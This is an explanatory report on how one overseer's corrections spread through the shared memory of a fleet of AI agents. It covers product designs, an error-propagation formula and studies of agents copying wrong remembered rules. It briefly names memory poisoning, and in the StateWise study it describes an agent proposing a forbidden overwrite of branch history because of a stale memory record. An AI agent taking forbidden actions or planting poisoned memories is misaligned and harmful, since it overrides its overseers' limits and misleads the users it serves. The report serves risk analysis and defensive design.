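# Risks of Propagating One Overseer's Corrections Across a Fleet of AI Agents

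## How one person's correction reaches many agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as reviewing code, updating a project plan or answering a question from company documents. Software companies now sell systems in which many agents share one memory. A correction that one person gives to one agent can then quickly change what all of them do, whether the correction is good or bad.

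An *overseer* is a user, reviewer or operator whose feedback the agent should follow. A *correction* is feedback from an overseer that tells the agent it did something wrong, or how to act differently. A *fleet* is a set of agents that one organisation runs on common instructions or memory. A *shared correction memory* is a store of past corrections that reaches agents other than the one the overseer corrected.

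Agents need a memory because a language model does not change between tasks. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model starts each task with only the text that the surrounding software gives it. If an overseer explains on Monday that the team has renamed a service, an agent that starts a new task on Tuesday will use the old name unless software has saved the explanation and supplies it again. Supplying it to two hundred agents then takes no more human effort than supplying it to one.

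Organisations want one person's correction to reach many agents mainly because expert time is scarce. Meta (2026) built a memory of this kind for one of its compliance domains, where the same types of question can come up across hundreds of product reviews and an expert may need days for one assessment. Turning an expert's feedback into precise edits by hand could take weeks. Meta automated most of that work, kept a human review at the end, and reports that assessment times fell from days to minutes. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's announcement of a memory product for agents running on its Claude models, reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97%. Both figures come from companies describing their own systems, and Rakuten's covers everything its agents record from their sessions, which may include few human corrections.

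### The four steps

A correction passes through four steps before it changes another agent's behaviour. Software detects the correction, stores it, retrieves it for a later task, and gives it to a model, which may or may not act on it. Each step can fail independently.

Corrections are easiest to notice when people make them openly. Unblocked, an assistant that answers a team's questions from connected sources, has a feature for this. According to Unblocked, when a colleague replies in a shared conversation that an answer is out of date, or gives it a thumbs-down with the right information, the system saves what it got wrong for everyone. Other feedback needs more interpretation. *How AI Teammates Build Memory* (2026), an Asana engineer's account of the agents in the company's work-management software, includes the example "always copy the data model reviewer on these tasks". People in the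 conversation know what "these tasks" means, but the phrase is unclear outside it, so whoever or whatever saves the instruction must work out which tasks the person had in mind. The set of situations a correction is meant to cover is its *scope*.

Meta ran into a related difficulty. Its first system sorted feedback by conversational form. It classified feedback that supplied information as evidence of a gap in the agent's knowledge, and feedback that redirected the agent as evidence of a faulty procedure. This did not work because an expert who corrects a conclusion may be exposing either problem, or a disagreement among the experts. The later version checks whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from the material it had. The procedure needs fixing if it could have, and otherwise the material does.

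Usually a language model writes the correction down as a short text, and the software stores it with some details of where it came from. In this report, a *rule* is any such stored instruction, whether it comes from one correction or several. Asana's software also links each memory to the project, task or document it concerns. Unblocked checks a correction against the organisation's connected sources before saving it as fact. If it cannot access the evidence, for instance because the evidence comes from a meeting, it saves the correction with the name of the person who made it.

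*Retrieval* is the selection of stored items that seem relevant to the current task. It is needed because a large memory will not fit usefully into every prompt. Software may select items by similarity of meaning, by filename, or by explicit link. Asana's agents receive one batch of memories when a task starts, including pinned instructions and relevant items found by search. Whenever they open a project or task, they also receive the memories that belong to it. Meta relies partly on written indexes that map features of a case to particular files, because people can then predict and audit which files the agent will load.

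A rule in the prompt still does not guarantee the behaviour. Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, tested five open models on cases where the right memory was available but conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The models fell back on the outdated fact in up to 46% of queries, and in up to 24% they applied the memory to something unrelated. When the memory held both an old and a revised version of a fact, 53% of answers gave the old one. These were tests of factual recall, so the rates may not carry over to instructions about how to work. They do show that the number of retrievals is a poor measure of how often behaviour changes, because a model can fail to apply a rule it has retrieved or apply it where it is irrelevant.

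### CodeRabbit's learnings

CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, and its documentation describes each step a correction takes. Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository* and propose changes to it through *pull requests*, which colleagues review before someone merges the change. CodeRabbit's agent comments on these requests, and when a programmer replies with a preference, the agent may save it as what the company calls a "learning".

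In CodeRabbit's example, the agent reviews some authentication middleware, the code that checks who a user is, and recommends nested try-catch blocks, which put one error handler inside another. A programmer replies that the team has found these blocks harder to debug in production and prefers to return early with a specific error code, which is cleaner and easier for its monitoring tools to track. The agent agrees, says in its reply that it has added a learning, and stores an instruction to favour the team's approach over nested try-catch blocks whenever it reviews authentication middleware. The record also includes the pull request number, the filename and the programmer's username.

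The stored learning is a fair summary of the reply but a little broader. The programmer spoke of "our auth middleware" and the team's own monitoring tools. The learning covers authentication middleware in general, and its stated reasons are readability and easier error tracking in production environments. This is fine within one repository, but the lost detail could matter in a company with several authentication systems and different monitoring tools.

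On CodeRabbit's hosted service, the new learning applies at first only to the pull request where it arose, and it stays there if the programmers close the request without merging it. If they merge it, into any branch, the learning becomes available across the repository and enters normal retrieval. The person who merges therefore also approves the wider use of the learning, but they are judging a change to the code and may never have looked at the learning itself.

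How far the learning then travels depends on a scope setting with three values:

- `local` restricts each review to the learnings of its own repository.
- `global` gives every review all of the organisation's learnings.
- `auto`, the default, behaves like `local` for public repositories and like `global` for private ones.

A company that keeps its code private and never changes this setting therefore shares learnings across the whole organisation. CodeRabbit warns that this default can suit diverse organisations badly. Its example is a company with a Python back end and a front end in React, a toolkit for web interfaces, where learnings about Python exception handling might wrongly influence reviews of React components. It recommends `local` for such cases.

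A second setting, the approval delay, determines whether an administrator can review a learning before it takes effect. It can be set from 0 to 30 days. At the default of 0, a learning from a chat takes effect without approval. At any higher value, the learning goes on a list of pending requests, where an administrator can reject it. If no one rejects it before the delay ends, the system approves it automatically, even if no administrator has looked at it. The delay does not cover learnings that the software infers during a review, which apply immediately to the pull request under review and nowhere else until it merges.

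A learning tied to a filename pattern becomes eligible for retrieval when a changed file matches the pattern, and the software then checks whether the learning is relevant to the change. CodeRabbit acknowledges that its agent sometimes appears to ignore learnings, which it attributes to overlapping context or conflicting instructions. It suggests adding a rule that tells the model to stop and reconsider the learnings before continuing. The company also advises programmers to decide, as they write a correction, whether it reflects a lasting team preference or a one-off exception. This is sensible advice, but it means that someone must decide how broadly a correction applies while they are in the middle of reviewing something else.

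### Other ways of sharing a memory

Asana's agents, which it calls AI Teammates, take instructions from several people at once. Asana's *AI Agents Built for Teams* (2026) describes their memory as essentially a list of text facts, which users can read on the agent's profile. An agent may use a memory only if the person who started the current task has permission to see the work that produced it. One colleague's feedback can still affect another's work. In Asana's example, a user receives a report in an unexpected format, checks the agent's memories, and finds a formatting preference that the agent picked up from a different team member the week before. The user can then change or remove it. This depends on someone noticing the problem, and an odd format is easier to notice than a wrong figure.

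Anthropic's Managed Agents keep their memories as files, and several agents can share a store with different access rights. For example, a company could give all its agents read-only access to an organisation-wide store and give each user a separate store that agents can write to. A correction made in conversation would then stay in that user's store until somebody copied it to the shared one. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. Netflix uses the product to carry corrections that people make mid-conversation into later sessions, so its staff don't have to update the agents' instructions by hand.

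Anthropic added a process called *dreaming* to Claude Managed Agents in May 2026, as a research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). On a schedule, it goes through past sessions and memory stores, looks for recurring mistakes and preferences that a team shares, and uses what it finds to reorganise the memory. This is a form of *consolidation*, the merging or rewriting of stored items into fewer, more general ones. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. Dreaming can also put a lesson from one agent's session into another agent's memory without anyone deciding to share it. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

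By contrast, Tencent's Team Memory, which the Chinese technology company released as a beta in August 2026, keeps each stored asset private to its owner by default. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, a report for the technology site VentureBeat, describes four kinds of asset: chat history, reusable procedures, linked pages made from documents, and a map of a codebase. The owner can share an asset with the team, with particular users, roles or agents, or with one agent only.

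The starting positions differ a good deal:

| System | Who can draw on a new item at first | What limits its spread |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | The pull request it came from | The merge, the scope setting and an optional approval delay |
| Unblocked | The whole organisation | Learning only from conversations that everyone can already read |
| Asana | Tasks started by people who can see the original work | Permissions on that work |
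| Anthropic | Agents with access to the store | Access rights that the developer sets |
| Tencent Team Memory | The owner | The owner's decision to share |

### The question put to Tencent

Within hours of Tencent's launch post, practitioners were asking what happens when a shared memory is wrong. Blake Murphy wrote on X that "a wrong fact written once now propagates to every teammate's agent" and asked how the system handles correction and expiry. Austin Green asked which memory takes precedence when two colleagues' agents have recorded contradictory facts about the same piece of software. In Tencent's documentation, Kerner found ownership, versions and status tracking for each asset, but no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already read and reused.

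As of early December 2026, Tencent does not appear to have answered publicly. In Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), a press release from six days after Kerner's article, the company again listed owner, version, status and usage history, along with review before sharing, but did not mention agents that have already used a bad item. Trendshift's *TencentCloud/TencentDB-Agent-Memory*, a page of activity statistics, shows 44 merged pull requests between 20 September and 19 November, and one of those could have added a process for dealing with such agents without an announcement.

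This question is hard for the other products too. Anyone in an organisation can tell Unblocked to forget or narrow a shared memory, and the system weighs its memories against connected sources, which may override an outdated one. Anthropic's developers can roll back a store. These measures change what agents read next, but they don't correct a report that an agent wrote last week from the wrong fact, or any note that a second agent made after reading it.

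### Three ways to go wrong, and a fleet to count them on

The overseer may be mistaken. If the programmer in CodeRabbit's example misjudged which style is easier to debug, later reviews would repeat the mistake. The lesson may also be broader than the correction justified (*overgeneralisation*), as when a preference about authentication code becomes advice on error handling everywhere. Or someone may plant a false correction on purpose, an attack known as *memory poisoning*.

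How much damage any of these does depends on how often the resulting rule applies. If a hypothetical fleet has 200 agents that each do 30 tasks a day, and the rule as written covers 4% of tasks, then it covers 240 of the fleet's 6,000 daily tasks. One person's correction could therefore alter the outcome of up to 240 tasks a day. The actual number may be lower, because the software may fail to retrieve the rule or the model may not follow it.

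## Estimating how far one overseer's mistake can spread

Anyone who runs a shared correction memory can estimate in advance how many errors a wrong rule would cause. The expected number is the product of five quantities:

> wrong actions = agents × tasks per agent per day × share of tasks matching the rule × compliance × days until someone notices

*Compliance* is the share of applicable cases in which an agent does what the rule says.

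In the hypothetical fleet of 200 agents, the wrong rule matches 4% of tasks, or 240 a day. The agents follow the rule in 70% of those tasks, or 168 a day. If nobody notices for five days, the fleet takes 840 wrong actions. If only one agent had learned the rule, it would have taken about 4 in the same period.

An operator can read the first two quantities from logs and estimate the third by checking how many of last month's tasks would have triggered the rule. Measuring compliance requires a test. Detection time is the hardest to predict because it depends on who looks at the agents' work and how visible the error is.

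The third quantity also needs care when the rule is too broad rather than simply wrong. Suppose the overseer was right about 1% of the fleet's tasks, but the stored rule matches 4%. Agents that follow the rule go wrong only in the other 3%, so the total falls from 840 to 630.

The formula gives every wrong action the same weight. Hundreds of oddly formatted comments may do less harm than one deleted database, so the operator should also consider the worst single action the rule could cause. The formula also leaves out the reports and notes that agents write based on the wrong rule.

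### What detection does to the comparison

The comparison of 840 with 4 assumes that both mistakes last five days. That is reasonable if someone audits the memory on a fixed schedule. If the operator relies on complaints, they also arrive sooner with a larger fleet. If users report one wrong action in 100, the first report comes after 100 wrong actions on average, whether one agent takes them or 200 do. A fleet that works around the clock reaches that number in about 14 hours, while a single agent needs about four months.

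After the first report, each day the rule stays in place adds 168 wrong actions if the whole fleet follows it, and fewer than one if a single agent does. A fleet operator with attentive users can therefore prevent many wrong actions by acting quickly on the first complaint.

Some errors produce few complaints because users may not notice them. The agents in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) fetched long lists page by page, following a rule to stop when a page held fewer items than the page limit. They assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items at a time by default, so they stopped after the first page and missed the rest. A user who receives such a list may not know that it is incomplete. When the researchers reworded the rule by hand, the completion rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The agents had derived the rule from their own experience, but an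 overseer could easily dictate the same one.

An agent is unlikely to flag errors in its own memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered records in an agent's memory and followed the effects through 20 scenarios. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and the agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to how it had composed the answer, because the record appeared to support what it had written. A person who checks an answer only against the memory could make the same misdiagnosis.

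The period in the formula should also run until the last agent stops using the rule, which may be some time after someone corrects it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this delay among the main failures of fleet memory. In its example, one agent updates a customer's shipping address while another agent keeps retrieving the old one.

### One overseer or two hundred

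Sharing corrections also changes how errors cluster, even when the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose first that 200 overseers each correct their own agent, and each has an independent 5% chance of misleading it. On average, 10 agents are wrong. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically differs from that average, is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. The chance that more than 20 agents are wrong is roughly one in a thousand.

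If one overseer with the same 5% chance of error instead instructs all 200 agents, the average number of wrong agents is still 10, but there is a 95% chance that none are wrong and a 5% chance that all of them are. The standard deviation is 200 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 44.

An organisation can also divide the fleet among several overseers:

| Overseers | Agents each instructs | Average number wrong | Standard deviation | Chance that none are wrong | Chance that at least half are wrong |
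|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 44 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 60% | 0.006% |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

With a single overseer, usually nothing goes wrong, so a clean record can be misleading. If each correction has a 5% chance of error, there is still about a 49% chance that none of 14 separate corrections has misled the fleet. The operator may then conclude that the arrangement is safe without having seen how large its failures are.

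The clustering is a problem when repair capacity is limited. A team that can clean up after 20 agents will almost always cope with the mistakes of 200 independent overseers. With one overseer, it will have nothing to do 95% of the time and ten times more than it can handle the other 5%. A better overseer makes failures less frequent but not smaller. An expert with a 1% error rate lowers the average number of misled agents to 2, but still misleads all 200 when wrong.

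Shared errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another, since the checker may have read the same rule. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes this point about agents that use the same language model, which can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much capital a firm would need to cover its agents' financial losses at the 99% level. In the model, the firm needs $2,245 for a lone agent but only $153 per agent for a fleet of 256 independent agents, because their losses partly average out. If the 256 agents share a base model, the firm needs $782 per agent.

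These two works are about shared models, and a shared correction memory adds a second common cause of failure, but the parallel is still useful for choosing overseers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a society can end up worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is individually the best, because the errors coincide. An organisation that lets its best expert instruct every agent faces a similar trade-off.

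Two hundred overseers are rarely independent in practice. They may have had the same training or rely on the same outdated handbook. If the correlation between any two overseers' errors is 0.1, the standard deviation for 200 of them rises from 3 to about 14, about the same as for ten independent overseers. Adding more overseers therefore protects less than it would if their errors were independent.

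### The reach of a correct fix

A correct fix spreads just as far as a mistake. If the overseer in the example is right, sharing the correction improves 168 tasks a day across the fleet, while keeping it to a single agent improves fewer than one. The case for sharing thus depends on how often corrections are wrong, how much harm a wrong one does, and how quickly someone finds it.

A simple inequality combines these. Let *p* be the chance that a correction is wrong, *B* the benefit each time an agent applies a correct rule, and *H* the harm each time it applies a wrong one. Let *L* be the number of days for which a correct rule stays useful and *D* the number of days for which a wrong one survives. Sharing does more good than harm on average if

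> (1 − *p*) × *B* × *L* > *p* × *H* × *D*

If correct and wrong rules match equally many tasks and agents follow them equally often, the number of agents, the number of tasks, the share of tasks that match and the compliance rate all cancel out. A larger fleet then increases both sides without changing which is larger.

With an error rate of 5%, a useful life of 100 days and detection in 5 days, sharing is beneficial on average unless the harm from a wrong application is more than 380 times the benefit of a correct one. If detection takes 50 days, the threshold falls to 38 times, and if the error rate is also 20%, it falls to 8. A threshold of 8 may be high enough for preferences about code style, but even 380 may be too low for actions that delete data or send money. Since the inequality concerns averages, an organisation that could not survive the whole fleet going wrong at once should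 require a wider margin.

The benefit *B* also has to be measured against what the other agents would have learned without sharing. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, compared shared and separate memories for 20 simulated users of web-browsing agents. At first, each user's agent had no experience of the websites it would be tested on, but another user's agent did. Sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers then redistributed the experience so that agents had more of what they needed in their own memories. The gain fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 when agents had about half of the relevant experience themselves, and to −0.13 when they had nearly all of it.

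Hu and colleagues also replaced the human demonstrations behind the memories with agents' own, less reliable attempts. Scores fell by 5.90 points with the shared memory and by 1.53 with the separate ones. The comparison is uneven, because the shared memory usually supplied lessons about the website the agent was using, while the separate ones held lessons from other sites. The result is consistent with bad information doing more harm when it is relevant to the task. The memories came from records of completed tasks, so the figures give only a rough idea of what sharing human corrections would achieve.

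Using different models across a fleet may not stop a lesson from spreading. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that stores of lessons from deployment feedback kept their value when moved between models, in both directions. This helps an organisation share lessons among all its agents, but a wrong lesson may transfer just as well.

### Evidence that agents copy what they read

The 70% compliance in the example is an assumption. Wu's tests of factual recall suggest the real figure could be lower. In several other experiments, agents copied much of what they retrieved from memory.

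Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each agent retrieves similar past tasks, along with what it did in them, and uses these as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 records and compared four rules for what to store afterwards:

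| What the agent stored | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference in network attacks was tiny. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call *experience following*. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, whether or not that output was good. If it was flawed, the agent then stores its own flawed result, which becomes an example for the next task.

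To isolate the effect of these errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tests with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start. When it had been storing everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap widened over the run. In another test, they added random noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, to the paths in the driving agent's initial memory. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new. A bad starting memory can therefore reduce performance without any feedback loop. They show this drop only as a curve, so its exact size is unclear.

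This study differs considerably from the case of one human overseeing many agents. Each agent read only its own memory, which held past attempts rather than instructions. The strictest storage rule represents a human reviewer who is never wrong, because the researchers simulated the reviewer by consulting the true answers. The language model's approvals are more like those of a fallible overseer. They helped the health-records agent a great deal but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had learned nothing.

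Newer models also copy false statements when they have no other information. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write invented facts to a shared store, then asked a separate reader questions that it could answer only from that store. When the store held one false statement and no competing true one, the reader repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests for all four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in 2026. When the store also held a true statement, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and sometimes gave both answers.

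The shared store makes this experiment more like a fleet than Xiong's, but the reader had no other source, whereas a working agent can usually consult code, documents or its own training. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent that could have checked, giving it one wrong memory record in each of 150 cases. In one example, the record says that a branch of the code is unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. The agent handled 38.7% of the cases correctly on its own and 93.3% when another system verified and repaired the record before the agent acted, though some of that improvement may come from an additional safety check on the action. In 100 real coding sessions, Peng and colleagues also found 40 likely cases of old information continuing to guide the agent despite evidence against it.

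### When a biased judge shapes later agents

An overseer can also mislead agents through a consistent preference, without stating a false fact. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether such a preference can pass from one agent to the next. A first agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and an artificial evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to store in memory. A second agent then answered new questions twice, once with this memory and once with a memory filled by an unbiased evaluator. Liu measured the distance between the scores of the two sets of answers, where zero means that the bias did not carry over.

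On DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.05 to 21.10. It fell to 2.03 when a language model merged and summarised the memories, probably because summaries are shorter. Rewriting can also bring errors back, as the next section explains. The distance was zero on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was also zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu ran that test only once. A second bias, towards answers that cite authorities, did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. An earlier run had shown a large effect for this bias, but Liu could not reproduce it.

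This setup is close to the case of one overseer, because a single judge's taste affects an agent that the judge never evaluated. But the evidence is weak. The comparison between models used 12 training questions and 6 test questions, and the biased evaluator's chosen answers averaged 298 words against 290 for the unbiased one, a small difference to produce such a large effect. The distance also doesn't measure how many tasks went wrong.

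*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, cites Liu's study for its finding that no level of contamination is safe, but omits the null results on newer models. The lowest level Liu tested was 20% of all memories. One bad rule among thousands is far below that, although it can still matter if the software retrieves it often.

### When a harmless convention reaches other users

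The closest evidence comes from *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when one agent serves several people and remembers what each of them told it. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them. In one, a user counting patients explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent later applies this definition when helping a colleague who means the calendar year. In another, a user of the workplace chat service Slack agrees with the agent that the general channel is for official announcements. A second user then asks for a survey to go to the channel with the most members, which is the general channel, but the agent posts it elsewhere and reaches half as many people.

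The researchers paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the GPT-4o agent completed correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The convention changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on two databases of hospital records, and in 57% on Slack. Yang and colleagues call this *unintentional cross-user contamination*.

The researchers tested one agent rather than a fleet, but a second agent reading the same memory would face much the same problem. The bigger difference is that they chose tasks to which the agent might misapply the convention. Their rates therefore correspond to compliance in the formula, and an operator must still multiply them by the share of tasks that match. If the hypothetical fleet behaved like Yang's agent, it would take about 690 to 850 wrong actions in five days.

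Many of these errors would be hard to notice. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked like normal results. On the other, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user would see.

Yang and colleagues also tried having a language model remove personal conventions from each interaction before the agent stored it. This cut contamination on Slack from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell less, from 71% to 33% on one and from 60% to 41% on the other, because the memory there also held the code the agent had written for the first user. The language model deleted the sentence about rounding costs or redefining a year, but the stored code still applied the convention, and the agent copied that code for the next user.

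## Choosing whether to store cases, rules or new model weights

In Yang and colleagues' hospital tests, one user's convention survived because it was stored as code as well as in a sentence. How an organisation stores a correction also affects how far a mistake in it spreads and how hard that mistake is to remove.

The organisation can store a correction in three main ways. It can keep the *case*, which is a record of the task, what the agent did, what the overseer said and how the task ended. Software then retrieves the case when a similar task comes up. The organisation can also have a language model write a general rule from the case. Or it can train the agents' model further, so that the correction changes its weights.

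In CodeRabbit's example, the case would be the authentication code, the agent's advice to nest try-catch blocks and the programmer's reply. The rule is the short instruction that CodeRabbit stores. To put the correction into the weights, someone would write training examples in which a reviewer recommends early returns and train the model further on them.

| | Case | Rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
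| Where a mistake can reach | Tasks similar enough to bring up the case | Every task the wording seems to cover | Any task the model does |
| How an operator can find it | By reading the record, which may be long | By reading a sentence or two, which may omit the reasons | Only by testing the model's behaviour |
| What removal takes | Deleting the case and any later cases that copied it | Deleting the rule and whatever agents wrote under its influence | Restoring an earlier model or training again |

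In the hypothetical fleet of 200 agents, the wrong rule matches 240 of the 6,000 daily tasks. If 0.5% of tasks resemble the original case closely enough for agents to retrieve it, they retrieve the wrong case in 30 tasks. A change to the weights is present in all 6,000 tasks, although most of the agents' answers may stay the same.

Rules are the easiest of the three to read, but a reviewer who sees a rule without the case behind it cannot tell whether the overseer meant it to apply as widely as it does. False reports also affect cases and broad rules differently, which matters when deciding whom to believe.

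### How an error outlives the rule that caused it

Deleting a wrong rule may not be enough, because agents have already acted on it and the software has recorded what they did. A language model that later looks for lessons in those records may write the same mistake down again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. The pagination rule from the previous section shows how it could happen:

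1. An agent follows the rule, which assumes 20 items a page, and stops after a first page of 5.
2. The software records that the agent fetched one page and reported five items. The user does not complain, so the task counts as a success.
3. A language model later reads a batch of these records and writes a new rule: "These lists fit on one page, so one request is enough."
4. Other agents follow the new rule, and the software records their work too.

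If the operator now deletes the first rule, the second stays in place. A search for the original wording would not find the second rule, because it doesn't mention 20 items. Even if the operator deletes both rules, the records remain, and a model can draw the same lesson from them again.

Wang and colleagues divide the risk into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the records a model reads include work done under a faulty rule. Let *α* be the chance that the model then writes a faulty rule, and *η* the chance that the software stores it. The chance of storing a new faulty rule in this way is

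> *q* × *α* × *η*

If these are 30%, 50% and 80%, the chance is 12% each time the model writes a rule. If it writes one every night and that chance stays the same, the chance of at least one new faulty rule in a week is about 59%. An operator can reduce *q* to zero by leaving out all records made under the faulty rule, if the software logged which rules each agent read. Reviewing new rules before storing them lowers *η*.

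The direct evidence for this loop is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of six settings, rules written from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues do not claim that one faulty rule caused the next. Some rules may look harmful only because agents retrieve them for hard tasks, and the same hard tasks would make the later rules look harmful too.

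They also tested the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The agent succeeded on 23% of tasks with no rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, the agent completed about five more tasks with useful rules and about one fewer with wrong rules. Counting only successes and failures reveals little about how much damage a failure does.

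### Writing guidance afresh for each task

Wang and colleagues' remedy, *Anti-Persistence*, stores only what agents did and whether it worked. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves up to five similar cases. It can give them to the agent unchanged or have a language model use them to write guidance for that task. The guidance may describe actions that worked, set out a plan, or warn against past mistakes, and the software discards it after the task.

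The software chooses among these four options by checking which worked best on up to ten similar past tasks, giving more weight to those that are more similar and more recent. It occasionally tries an option it has used less. It also subtracts a small penalty from the score when writing guidance took an extra call to the model.

The tests of Anti-Persistence used three open models in text simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and simulation, agents using Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks. Agents that stored only cases succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored only rules and similar summaries on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. Agents using Anti-Persistence also made slightly fewer model calls,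 about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 to 10.2 for the others.

These systems differ in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. In four settings, Wang and colleagues let the agent write guidance as usual but changed whether the software discarded it or stored it for later tasks:

| Model | Simulation | Success if discarded | Success if stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
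| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

On household chores, Llama-4-Scout scored 29.3% with no memory and slightly lower with stored guidance. The stronger Qwen model lost much less.

Filtering the stored rules had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 vet each rule raised the success rate of a rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

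All of this guidance came from the agents' own experience, but an overseer may know something that no record of past work contains, such as a policy that starts next month. The memory must then keep the overseer's words as part of the case, since no model could infer them. An administrator also cannot approve guidance beforehand if it is generated only when a task begins, and two agents may receive different guidance from the same correction. An organisation that must show which instructions its agents were following would at least need to log the temporary guidance, without feeding it back to the agents.

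### What repeated rewriting does

Many memory systems ask a language model to revise the stored lessons whenever new experience arrives. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this damages a memory even when the experience is sound. The test used 19 puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid becomes another. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without a memory. It then built a memory from the correct solutions, revising its lessons after each puzzle. With that memory, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%.

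When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same, so the damage came from how the model updated the memory.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Without memory, the model solved each puzzle at least once in ten attempts. After ten rounds of updates, it never solved 13 of them, and its average accuracy had dropped from 58.5% to 38.5%.

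To find out which part of the updating does the harm, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update in a longer run:

| How the model updated the memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
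| Kept the original cases and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Banning it recovered about 7 percentage points, and hiding the old lessons from the model recovered 20 more, so an early mistake apparently influences later lessons even when the model cannot edit anything. Allowing deletion also helped, so an organisation can avoid rewriting without keeping every lesson.

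Stronger models do not escape the problem. The researchers gave four of them full control of their own memory over 400 steps:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 did better at the end than it would have without a memory. The early rise can mislead someone running a fleet, because a trial that ends near the peak would suggest that the memory works well.

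The decline came from deterioration in the lessons themselves. Models had merged lessons from different kinds of task or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and that omission can occur even in a single note. Prompt length does not explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) changed accuracy by fewer than 4 points. A memory revised across a series of 15 science tasks accumulated overgeneralised lessons at about five times the rate of memories built separately for each task. In a shopping memory, one bad procedure kept the agent clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting it raised the success rate.

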